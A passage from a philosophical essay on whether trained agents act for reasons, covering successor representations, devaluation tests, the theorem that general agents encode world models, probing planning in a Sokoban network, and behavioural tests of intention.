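Suppose the agent now starts partway along each path, at state 3 or 4, and finds that the rewards have swapped. It updates two numbers, R(5) and R(6). When it next evaluates states 1 and 2, it calculates values of 1 and 10, so its preference has changed even though it hasn't gone back to either state.

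Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same but the paths swap, so that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The agent learns this about 3 and 4. But what it stores for state 1 still includes a visit to 5, so it will keep preferring state 1 until it has travelled from there again. A model-based agent would combine 1 → 3 with 3 → 6 and immediately work out that state 1 now leads to 6.

| Method | After the rewards swap | After the paths cross |
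|---|---|---|
| Model-free | still prefers 1 | still prefers 1 |
| Successor representation | switches to 2 | still prefers 1 |
| Model-based | switches to 2 | switches to 2 |

In *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ida Momennejad and colleagues had people learn two paths, then relearn either the rewards or the connections while starting from the middle, and finally say which starting point they preferred. People revised their preferences more after the rewards changed than after the connections changed. A purely model-free learner would not have revised its preferences in either case, and a purely model-based one would have revised them in both. People did adjust somewhat when the connections changed, so the successor representation can't be all they use either. A second experiment, in which people chose their own moves, showed the same difference between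 reward changes and connection changes.

An agent with a successor representation seems to me to have reasons. It prefers state 1 because state 1 leads to state 5, which has a high reward, and it drops the preference as soon as that reward disappears. If the paths change so that state 1 no longer leads to state 5, the agent's belief about state 1 can be out of date because it hasn't drawn a conclusion from two things it has learned. People often make the same mistake. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed may still set off on her usual route to work because she hasn't connected the news with her journey. Her reason for driving that way is to get to work, even though she is wrong that the route will get her there.

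### Testing projective simulation

Mautner and colleagues call the basic version of projective simulation "model-free". Would the machine's weights change after devaluation, before any new trials with the lever?

The rule for changing a link runs only after the machine acts, and it has no term for the current value of food. If the engineers set the food's value to 0 while the machine is idle, the link from "lever" to "press" keeps its weight of 9, and the machine still presses with probability 0.9.

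Forgetting can make it look as if the machine has passed. Suppose it spends ten rounds in another room, learning that the food is now worthless, and forgets 2% of its extra weight in each round. The weight for pressing falls from 9 to about 7.5, and the chance of pressing falls from 0.9 to 0.88. But a second machine that spends ten rounds getting food that still has value forgets just as much about the lever. The test measures the difference between the two machines, which is zero.

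The optional reward tags don't help either. The tag on pressing stays positive until the machine presses again and gets nothing. The tag would then change quickly, but by then the machine would be learning from new presses, which the empty lever was meant to rule out.

A larger network has a better chance. Suppose the walk goes from "lever" to a clip of food, and from there to "press". *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* (de Wit and Dickinson, 2009) discusses theories of human and animal action with this structure, in which the thought of a goal calls to mind the action that used to achieve it. If the food clip's links have weight 9 to "press" and weight 1 each to "eat" and "spit out", the machine goes from food to pressing with probability 9/11, or 0.82. Now we give it bad food and reward it with 1 each of the eight times it spits the food out. The link to "spit out" rises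 to 9, and the probability of going from food to pressing drops to 9/19, or 0.47, although the machine hasn't touched the lever.

A comparison machine that gets good food, and eight rewards for eating it, also presses less. Its link from food to "eat" rises to 9, and its chance of passing from food to pressing drops to the same 0.47. So although the first machine's change looks like the right response, both machines press less because the food clip now has a strong link to something else. Whether the food was good or bad made no difference, because the network doesn't record it.

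Pazem and colleagues built Free Energy Projective Simulation with the parts that the basic model lacks. Its memory contains a world model, whose links carry the probabilities of moving from one believed state to another after each action. These links gain weight when they help the agent predict its next observation correctly. As in other active inference agents, preference probabilities encode what the agent is after. The agent then works out the weights in its policy from the two together, by finding the action with the lowest expected free energy:

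G(action) = expected surprise, judged by the preferences − uncertainty about the next state

The surprise of an observation is minus the natural logarithm of its preference probability, so preferred observations have low surprise. Subtracting the uncertainty favours actions whose results the agent can't yet predict, which makes it explore.

We can apply this formula to the lever, leaving out effort. Pressing brings food with probability 0.8, and waiting never does. The uncertainty about the result is therefore 0.50 for pressing and 0 for waiting.

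| Preference for food / no food | G(press) | G(wait) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.01 | 1.31 | press |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.69 | press |
| 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.31 | wait |

When the preference for food turns into an aversion, the agent stops pressing without any new trials, provided it recalculates its policy. If the engineers changed the preferences but kept the old policy weights, the agent would go on pressing like the basic model.

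In the middle row, the agent no longer has a preference about getting food, but it still presses because the result is uncertain and it is built to seek out uncertainty. An experimenter who saw only the presses would wrongly call this a habit. Pazem and colleagues mention a "curiosity trap", in which an agent keeps choosing actions with random results. Such an agent chooses badly, but its choices still depend on its predictions and preferences.

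### Can a habit have a reason?

An animal has to pass both tests. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats that, after a drug treatment, seemed to respond to changes in the value of food but not to changes in the link between pressing and food. Their pressing may not have depended on a belief about what it would do. Rats also poke their noses less into the place where food arrives once the food has lost its value, but this poking can be a Pavlovian response, which a signal for food triggers whatever the response achieves. By Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, such rats show the desire but not the belief.

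Failing a devaluation test can also mislead. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if the experimenter doesn't put people off the outcome thoroughly enough, their goal-directed actions will look like habits. The other test can make the opposite error and miss a habit, as Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. Machines are easier to test because an engineer can set the value of food to exactly 0, and can run two copies of the same memory with the value changed in only one.

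Even a clear failure doesn't mean that habits and reasons never go together. Nelson's example of a habit is switching on the light when entering a dark room. Suppose a woman does this every evening without thinking. One evening her husband is asleep in the room, and she stops before she reaches the switch. Habit normally produces the movement, but what she wants can still prevent it. It seems natural to say that on the other evenings she switches on the light to see, even without thinking about it.

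Adams's heavily trained rats, by contrast, kept pressing even after they had learned to dislike the food. They had formed the habit because pressing got them food, but that was no longer why they pressed. Many human habits fall somewhere in between. The same woman may keep flicking the switch for a week after the bulb has gone, yet still remember not to wake her husband. How far she acts for a reason depends on how reliably a change in what she believes or wants would stop her.

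The timing of the test also matters. Imagine a machine that works out the best action for every situation each night, using its world model and current preferences, and follows the resulting table all the next day. If food loses its value at noon, the machine will keep pressing the lever for it until midnight, so it will fail the test that afternoon but pass it the next morning. It makes more sense to say that this machine acts for reasons and is slow to update than that it switches to habit every day at noon. The basic projective simulation agent never does an equivalent calculation, so its weights can't reflect the food's lost value until it has pressed the lever again and gone unrewarded.

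Nelson also quotes a diary entry by a man who meant to get his car out. On his way to the garage, he passed through the back porch and put on his wellington boots and gardening jacket. He had a reason for walking through the porch. If we asked why he put on the boots, he could only say that he usually puts them on there, which explains why he did it but gives no reason for wearing them to drive.

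## Does a capable agent have to contain probabilities about the world?

The machine that estimates how often a press brings food has a place in memory for that number because its designers put one there. A model-free agent is built without one, but would it have to learn the probabilities anyway if it became good at enough different tasks?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and an agent can keep looking at it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. It proves that anyone who knows how such an agent would act can calculate, to within a certain error, how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

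Richens and colleagues call these probabilities a world model, but other researchers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the term also covers video generators and learned simulators, and that some people regard a policy as implicitly containing a world model.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities stay the same over time, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

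The agent is goal-conditioned, meaning it receives a goal as input and picks each action based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. Richens and colleagues also assume that the same goal and history always lead to the same action. The lever machine isn't goal-conditioned, because it only pursues the reward its designers fixed.

The simplest goals are to bring something about now, at the next step, or eventually. A longer goal can combine these in sequence and include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out several repairs in order, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

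The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.9, an agent with a failure rate of at most 0.2 achieves it with probability at least 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The theorem requires this standard for every goal up to some depth n. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate that we can calculate from the policy then satisfies

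error ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 501 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent has to encode the lever's 0.8 probability quite accurately if it can handle long enough goals. But for the rare event in the last row, the error can be twice as large as the probability itself, so the agent might act as though something that happens one time in a hundred never happens.

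### Reading probabilities off choices

The proof includes a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose an agent that accepts goals is in a room with the lever, which delivers food for 80% of presses, and with a red button and a blue button that do nothing. An experimenter gives it an either-or goal:

- press the red button, then get food from at most k of the next ten lever presses, or
- press the blue button, then get food from more than k of them.

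Once the agent has pressed a button and started on the lever, it can't influence how often food comes, so its skill lies only in choosing the right button. When k is 7, red would succeed with probability 0.32 and blue with probability 0.68, so a perfect agent presses blue. When k is 8, the probabilities are 0.62 for red and 0.38 for blue, so it presses red. The experimenter sees it switch to red at 8 out of 10 presses and estimates the probability of food as 0.8. These goals have a depth of 21, because each of the 10 lever presses adds two sub-goals (pressing the lever and getting the specified result) and the coloured button adds one.

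An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can press the wrong button if that button has at least half the right one's chance of success. It still has to press blue when k is 7, because 0.32 is less than half of 0.68. It can press either when k is 8, and it has to press red when k is 9. The experimenter therefore sees it switch at 8 or 9 and estimates 0.8 or 0.9.

The same method shows why an agent can fail to learn about rare events. If food followed one press in a hundred, the probability of getting no food in 25 presses would be 0.78. Red would be the right choice for every k, just as it would for a lever that never worked. "Food at least once" would become the better choice only if the goals included at least 69 presses.

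These goals amount to bets, and using bets to measure belief is a much older idea. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly someone believes something by the bets he would accept. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but could cross the fields to ask someone. The further he is willing to walk, the less sure he must be.

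We can apply Ramsey's idea to the estimating machine by varying the value of food to it while keeping the penalty for each press at 0.3. The machine presses when food is worth more than 0.375 and waits when food is worth less. At the switching point, the penalty equals the probability of food times its value, so the machine must be acting on a probability of 0.3 ÷ 0.375 = 0.8.

Ramsey also had to work out how much people value the prizes, since someone might turn down a bet because she doubts she will win or because she doesn't want the prize. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming we know the agent's goal. Their theorem also uses the agent's success to recover how the world really is, whereas Ramsey's bets reveal what a person believes, whether or not it is true.

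Suppose the lever works only 60% of the time, but after a lucky run our agent acts on a probability of 0.8. It still switches buttons at 8, which correctly reveals its belief. But when k is 7, it presses blue, which succeeds with probability 0.17, when red would have succeeded with probability 0.83. Its failure rate on this goal is about 0.8, and at that rate the theorem guarantees only an error below 0.35.

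Richens and colleagues mention a variant closer to Ramsey. If we assume that the agent's choices are good according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. This variant is more useful for studying motivating reasons, because people often act on false beliefs. However, it assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we were trying to find out.

### Agents with only immediate goals

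Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. If we ask it for food immediately, it should press the lever whether pressing works 80% of the time and waiting never does, or pressing works 30% of the time and waiting 10%. Pressing is optimal whenever it works at least as often as waiting, so the agent's choice to press is compatible with any probability that pressing works. The theorem shows that this holds even for an agent that handles every immediate goal perfectly.

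This rules out many of the simplest learning machines. The defender in the invasion game only has to block the next attack, so its success doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover probabilities from its policy.

Ramsey's method can still work on a machine that makes only immediate choices, because the method varies the size of the prize, whereas a goal is either met or not. But it fails on a lever machine that stores only the value of pressing. That machine fails the devaluation test, which means its choice doesn't change when the prize does, so there is no switching point to find.

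### How well the method works

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 with 500 steps and goals up to depth 10, and 0.031 with 10,000 steps and goals up to depth 200.

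Increasing the maximum goal depth from 10 to 600 helped much more with the experienced agents. It reduced the error from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for those with 500. This makes sense if the method recovers the agents' own estimates, because testing an agent on longer goals can't correct its mistakes. The method also worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which gave them a worst-case failure rate of 1, where the theorem provides no guarantee.

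However, these agents were model-based. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model from choices alone, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid the theorem by acting randomly if its failure rate is below 1/2. Randomness does weaken the guarantee. For a probability of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, the largest possible error of a perfect agent rises from 0.10 to about 0.18. An agent with a failure rate of 1/2 can avoid the theorem entirely, because it can meet the standard by tossing a coin every time to choose between red and blue.

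Cifuentes also drops the assumption that the agent can see which state it is in, and the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After making the right first choice, the agent can wander at random until it happens to complete the required attempts, and it can achieve the goal without knowing that it has. If the goals were instead about what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

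These results make the original theorem less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The set of goals includes bets about each transition, and an agent that does well on all of them has to act as if it knew the odds. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also be enough, but they haven't shown which ones, so it is still unclear how much an agent would have to encode just to be good at, say, repairing machines.

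No real agent is equally good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses using only its goal and the current state will exceed any failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition.

Their method gives the agent a choice between getting a result exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. In ten lever presses, food is more likely to come exactly 8 times than 7 if its probability on each press is above 8/11, and exactly 9 times than 8 if that probability is above 9/11. A perfect agent that prefers 8 to both 7 and 9 therefore puts the probability between 0.73 and 0.82, and taking the midpoint gives an error of at most 0.045. For a lever that works 80% of the time, an agent failure rate of 0.1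 raises the maximum error to 0.077, and including more presses in the goals can't reduce it below 0.02.

Lu and colleagues need the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, to test which transitions an agent has mastered. In a maze with 625 positions, they put a key and a door where the agent had passed this test, and a pen and paper where it had failed. The agent took near-optimal routes to fetch the key and open the door, but it often got stuck in loops on the writing task. Such an agent might have a good reason for its route to the door but be unable to navigate a few squares away.

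They also prove that if an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can construct an imaginary environment in which the same behaviour would do well. Someone who assumed the agent was competent could then credit it with accurate beliefs about a world it doesn't live in, which is a more sophisticated version of attributing opinions to Dennett's lectern.

### Encoded, represented and used

Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a world model. They don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no claims about what the agent knows.

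Suppose an engineer knows that the lever works 80% of the time and writes a table with eleven lines, one for each value of k from 0 to 10. The first eight lines contain "blue" and the last three contain "red". A machine that looks up its choice in this table makes the right choice for all eleven goals, and we can infer the 0.8 from where blue changes to red. But the machine never calculates with that probability, and nothing in it would change if the lever broke.

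Similarly, a recipe's instruction to take a cake out after forty minutes encodes facts about how heat moves through batter. A physicist might be able to work out some of those facts from the recipe, but those facts are not the cook's reason for opening the oven.

The natural reply is that a table would be far too big, because according to Cifuentes the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, and no machine could store an answer for each. This resembles Dennett's reply to Block's conversation machine, and it makes it likely that a broadly competent agent contains something more organised than a table. But the proof doesn't rely on the number of goals, because it needs only about n of them to recover a given probability.

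We therefore need to separate three claims. A policy encodes a probability if we can calculate it from what the agent would do. The agent represents the probability if one of its internal states stands for it. The agent uses the probability if that state helps produce the action in the way a belief with that content should.

The eleven-line table encodes 0.8 without representing it. If the machine also wrote 0.8 to a log file that its controller never read, it would represent the probability but not use it. The estimating machine does use it, since overwriting the 0.8 with 0.2 would make the machine stop pressing. On Davidson's view, a reason must be a cause of the action, so only a probability that the agent uses can be part of its reason for acting.

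### Changing a plan inside a network

Researchers can test whether an agent uses something it represents by changing the representation and seeing what the agent does. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

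The agent is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning over 250 million steps, without an explicit world model. It updates its internal memory three times before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

They guessed that the network might track two things about every square on the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never".

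They looked for this information with linear probes. Each probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for a square, calculates a weighted sum of them for each of the five possible answers, and picks the answer with the highest sum. The probes predicted the agent's later behaviour far better than similar probes given only the board.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network first marked out a shorter route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. The probes' predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as we would expect if the network was using the time to improve its plan.

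This evidence supports the claim that the network represents a plan, but a probe could pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels where the agent normally took a short route instead of a long one, and altered the network's memory as it played. For squares on the short route, they added the pattern of numbers that the probe associated with "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for moving, or pushing the box, in the required direction.

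They did this in 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. As a comparison, they added random patterns of similar size. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route:

| Layer altered | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
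| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, so their averages are only a rough guide, but the probe patterns did much better in almost every comparison. A level counted only if the agent went on to solve it, so the changes did more than disrupt the agent. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes also detected a new plan that followed the long route.

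Richens and colleagues warn that tests like this can be circular. If we assume that an agent will respond coherently when we alter its world model, we have already assumed that it has one. But Bush and colleagues didn't have to assume a coherent response, because they could have found that their patterns worked no better than random ones.

Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes largely from examples. They also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

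The main limitation for our purposes is that Sokoban involves no chance. Pushing a box in a given position always has the same result, so the agent has no odds to learn. Bush and colleagues found a plan inside the network for what the agent will do and where the boxes will go, but a network could use such a plan without containing anything like the lever machine's 0.8.

A similar experiment in an environment with chance could test whether an agent uses a probability. Researchers would give the agent the red and blue buttons, see it switch at 8, and look for an internal state that seems to represent 0.8. They would then change that state to represent 0.3 and offer the same choices again. If the agent switched at 3, and also stopped relying on the lever when it had a better way to get food, that would be good evidence that it uses the probability. If it still switched at 8, the state they had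 found would not be part of its reasons.

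## How can we tell from behaviour what a trained system intends?

A mouse comes to a fork in a maze and goes left. It may want food and believe that the food is on the left, or it may want to avoid food and believe that the food is on the right. The same behaviour fits several different sets of beliefs and goals, a problem called underdetermination. The method for recovering an agent's probabilities from its choice of button avoided this problem by assuming that we knew the agent's goal. With a trained system, we may not know its goal or what it has learned to expect.

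In a lever machine, a lower probability and a higher value can offset each other in the same way. If the effort of pressing subtracts 0.3 from its value, pressing is worth 0.5 both to a machine that puts the probability of food at 0.8 and values a portion at 1, and to one that puts the probability at 0.4 and values a portion at 2. Halving the portions reduces this to 0.1 for both. We can tell the machines apart by offering guaranteed food as an alternative to pressing. With the original portions, the first machine will take any offer above half a portion, and the second will take any offer above a quarter.

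This works only if both machines choose whatever they value more. If a machine might be bad at getting what it wants, almost any goal can explain any choice it makes.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn about a person's goals without assuming anything about how rational she is. They describe her with a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each state, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and mistakes.

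An observer who knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation still can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the agent's policy.

The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation down, and they find that three absurd explanations do very well:

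- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever she wants.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and she always picks the best action.
- At every moment she wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst action.

Any correct explanation gives us her policy once we apply the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no correct explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the absurd explanations is just the policy plus a few lines of code, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation there is. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since we could always invent one that gives our favourite explanation a very short name.)

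A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include its exact strength and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from examples that the sensible explanation is longer, and don't claim to have proved it.

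They also show that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which every goal is reversed and the planner does the opposite of what it should. In the lever case, the mirror image is a machine that hates food, enjoys effort and always chooses the option it likes least. Pressing is worth −0.5 to it and waiting is worth 0, so it presses.

For a machine this simple, the mirror image looks like the same explanation in different notation. A designer could store −1 for food and 0.3 for effort and program the machine to choose the lowest total. We would call those numbers costs, and nobody would conclude that the machine hated food. The mirror image becomes a serious rival only when a system can want something that its behaviour doesn't tend to bring about. People can, since someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may still want to quit.

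Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from observation alone. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Dennett's strategy can avoid this problem only because the interpreter starts from such assumptions, which the behaviour doesn't provide.

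### What the mathematics of "as if" can prove

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which beliefs and goals we could consistently attribute to a system if we assumed it was rational. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full definitions and proofs.

They describe a system only by its outward behaviour. At each step it produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input. Its future behaviour can depend on both. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but nothing about how it works inside.

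The observer then imagines an environment for the system and a success signal that may occur at each step. McGregor and colleagues call this pair a teleo-environment. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes about the world, and the signal represents its supposed goal, which is to make success happen at least once. The system doesn't have to receive the signal. The observer may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed in the imagined environment.

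For example, suppose a machine always presses the lever, and waiting never brings food. The machine behaves as if it wanted food, but we can attribute to it either the belief that 80% of presses bring food or the belief that only 10% do, because always pressing is the best policy in both cases.

We can attribute some beliefs and goals to every system, even a stone, because if success is equally likely whatever the system does, then any behaviour is optimal. A stricter requirement is that the attributed beliefs and goals make the observed behaviour the *only* optimal one, so that we could predict the behaviour from them. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic systems, and no others, can meet this requirement.

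We can derive any deterministic system's behaviour from some set of beliefs and goals. In an environment where the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from what it actually does, its actual behaviour is the only optimal one. This can't work for a system that acts randomly, such as the machine whose memory link makes it press nine times in ten. If pressing gives a better chance of success than waiting, the machine should always press. If both are equally good, always pressing is just as good as pressing nine times in ten. So we can't derive the 0.9 from any beliefs and goals of this kind.

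That changes when the system has limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical-looking exits but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he always drives on, he misses both. If he drives on with probability c at each exit, he succeeds with probability c(1 − c), which is highest when c is 1/2. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this well-known problem to show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for a system with limited memory.

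Their most surprising result is about how the attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a machine has to get at least one parcel to a customer. It sends one in the morning, which reaches her 90% of the time, but the machine never finds out whether the parcel arrived. If she gets the parcel, she goes to work, and otherwise she waits at home. The machine can send a second parcel in the afternoon. It should send this one to her home, although she is probably at work, because if she is at work she already has the first.

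We can describe the machine as choosing as if it were now certain that she is at home. This belief comes from updating both on what the machine has observed and on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, which McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering. Alternatively, we can say that it still thinks there is a 90% chance that she is at work, but that a second parcel wouldn't count as a success there. Both descriptions predict the same choice, so even if a machine is ideally rational, we may be unable to tell from its behaviour which probability it is acting on.

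This makes it easy, perhaps too easy, to attribute beliefs and goals. We can always say that a deterministic system believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does, but that is no more informative than the opinions we gave to Dennett's lectern. McGregor and colleagues agree that such an attribution is rarely, if ever, useful. But their framework doesn't yet let us rank attributions or say when the intentional stance works better than the physical stance. They suspect the answer lies in limits on what a system can remember or compute.

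McGregor and colleagues also don't say whether the systems they describe are really agents. People have long disagreed about whether thermostats are agents, and McGregor and colleagues want a theory that explains in what sense a thermostat behaves like one, even if it lacks something that true agency requires. Their results give them another reason for caution, because if every deterministic system is the ideal pursuer of some goal, ideal pursuit of a goal can't distinguish agents from mere devices. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a statistical method for making that distinction from behaviour. Such a method has to rely on assumptions about which goals are plausible.

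### Would it have acted if the outcome were guaranteed?

So far the observer has only known what the system does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention by what the system would do if a particular outcome no longer depended on its action. In the paper's first definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent as the one it took, had that outcome been guaranteed under the other action.

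In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 20 to him, the garage is worth 5, and he doesn't care about the car:

| What we guarantee in any case | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 15 | 0 |
| the insurance payment | 15 | 20 |
| the destruction of Alice's car | 15 | 0 |

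If Bob were going to get the payment anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the payment. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so destroying it was a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

The definition also covers means to an end. If a robot fetches coffee, it intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there. The definition also makes intention depend on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a familiar philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

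The first version fails when an agent has several reasons and no single one is enough. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. She also gets a newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each of the three benefits she cares about is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If we guarantee her one of these benefits whether or not she donates, keeping the money is worth 4 and she still donates, so the first version implies that she intended none of them. But if we guarantee two, keeping the money is worth 8, so she keeps it.

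Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that would make the alternative just as good, and no smaller part of that set would be enough. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair, but the newsletter belongs to no such set, because removing it from any set makes no difference.

The last refinement deals with chance. Suppose a spy signals the position of a minefield to enemy submarines, hoping to lead them into it. Sometimes the signal doesn't get through, and a submarine enters the minefield by chance. The spy wanted this but didn't intentionally cause it. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee the outcome only in certain settings, which are ways the chance events could turn out, and again require that no smaller set of them would be enough.

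We can apply this to the lever. Suppose there are ten equally likely settings. In eight of them pressing brings food, and in one of those eight the food would come even if the machine waited. Pressing is worth 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.1. To make waiting just as good, we have to guarantee food in four more settings. The setting where food comes anyway is never one of the four, because guaranteeing food there changes nothing. So the machine intentionally causes the food in the seven settings where food comes only if it presses.

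### Where the learned probability comes in

To apply this definition, we need to know how good each action seems to the agent. That depends on what Ward and colleagues call its subjective causal model, which includes its goals and its beliefs about what affects what and how likely each result is. A learned world transition probability can be part of this model.

Suppose pressing the lever also warms a tile under the machine, and this warmth is worth 0.5 to it. One machine has learned that food follows 80% of its presses and never comes when it waits. For this machine, pressing is worth 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0 and waiting is worth 0. Guaranteeing only the food would raise the value of waiting to 0.8, and guaranteeing only the warmth would raise it to 0.5, so in either case the machine would still press. Guaranteeing both would raise it to 1.3, and the machine would wait. It therefore presses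 for both the food and the warmth.

Another machine has learned that food comes 80% of the time whether it presses or not. Pressing is worth 1.0 to this machine too, but waiting is already worth 0.8. If we guarantee the warmth, waiting is worth 1.3. Guaranteeing the food that a press would bring makes no difference, because by the machine's estimate that food would come anyway. So it presses only for the warmth.

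Both machines press, both like food and warmth equally, and they may even use the same lever. They have different reasons for pressing only because they have learned different probabilities of getting food when they wait. The 0.8 helps determine which outcomes the machine acts for, though neither machine is trying to achieve it. In Davidson's terms, the 0.8 is part of the belief that connects the action with what the agent wants.

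### Testing intentions without knowing beliefs

Since we usually can't inspect a trained system's causal model, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. We guarantee the outcome in the real environment and see whether the system changes its policy. If it does, it intended the outcome, again provided no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have produced the change.

They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. First, the agent must choose the best policy after every possible change to its environment. Second, it must depart from the alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better. Without the second condition, an agent might keep pressing even when free food made waiting just as good, and we would miss its intention.

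The machine that estimates how often a press brings food fails the first condition, because it keeps pressing when we give it free food. On the subjective definition it presses to get food, so the behavioural test does not detect its intention. The machine with only a memory link also keeps pressing, but it has no such intention. A negative result is hard to interpret unless we know that the system could have noticed the change and responded to it.

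Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. They trained another agent on levels with the coin in many places. This agent no longer ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They admit that a complete test would have to check every smaller set of outcomes, which isn't feasible.

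They also try the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They give it a prompt, add a sentence that guarantees some outcome, and check whether the meaning of its answer changes.

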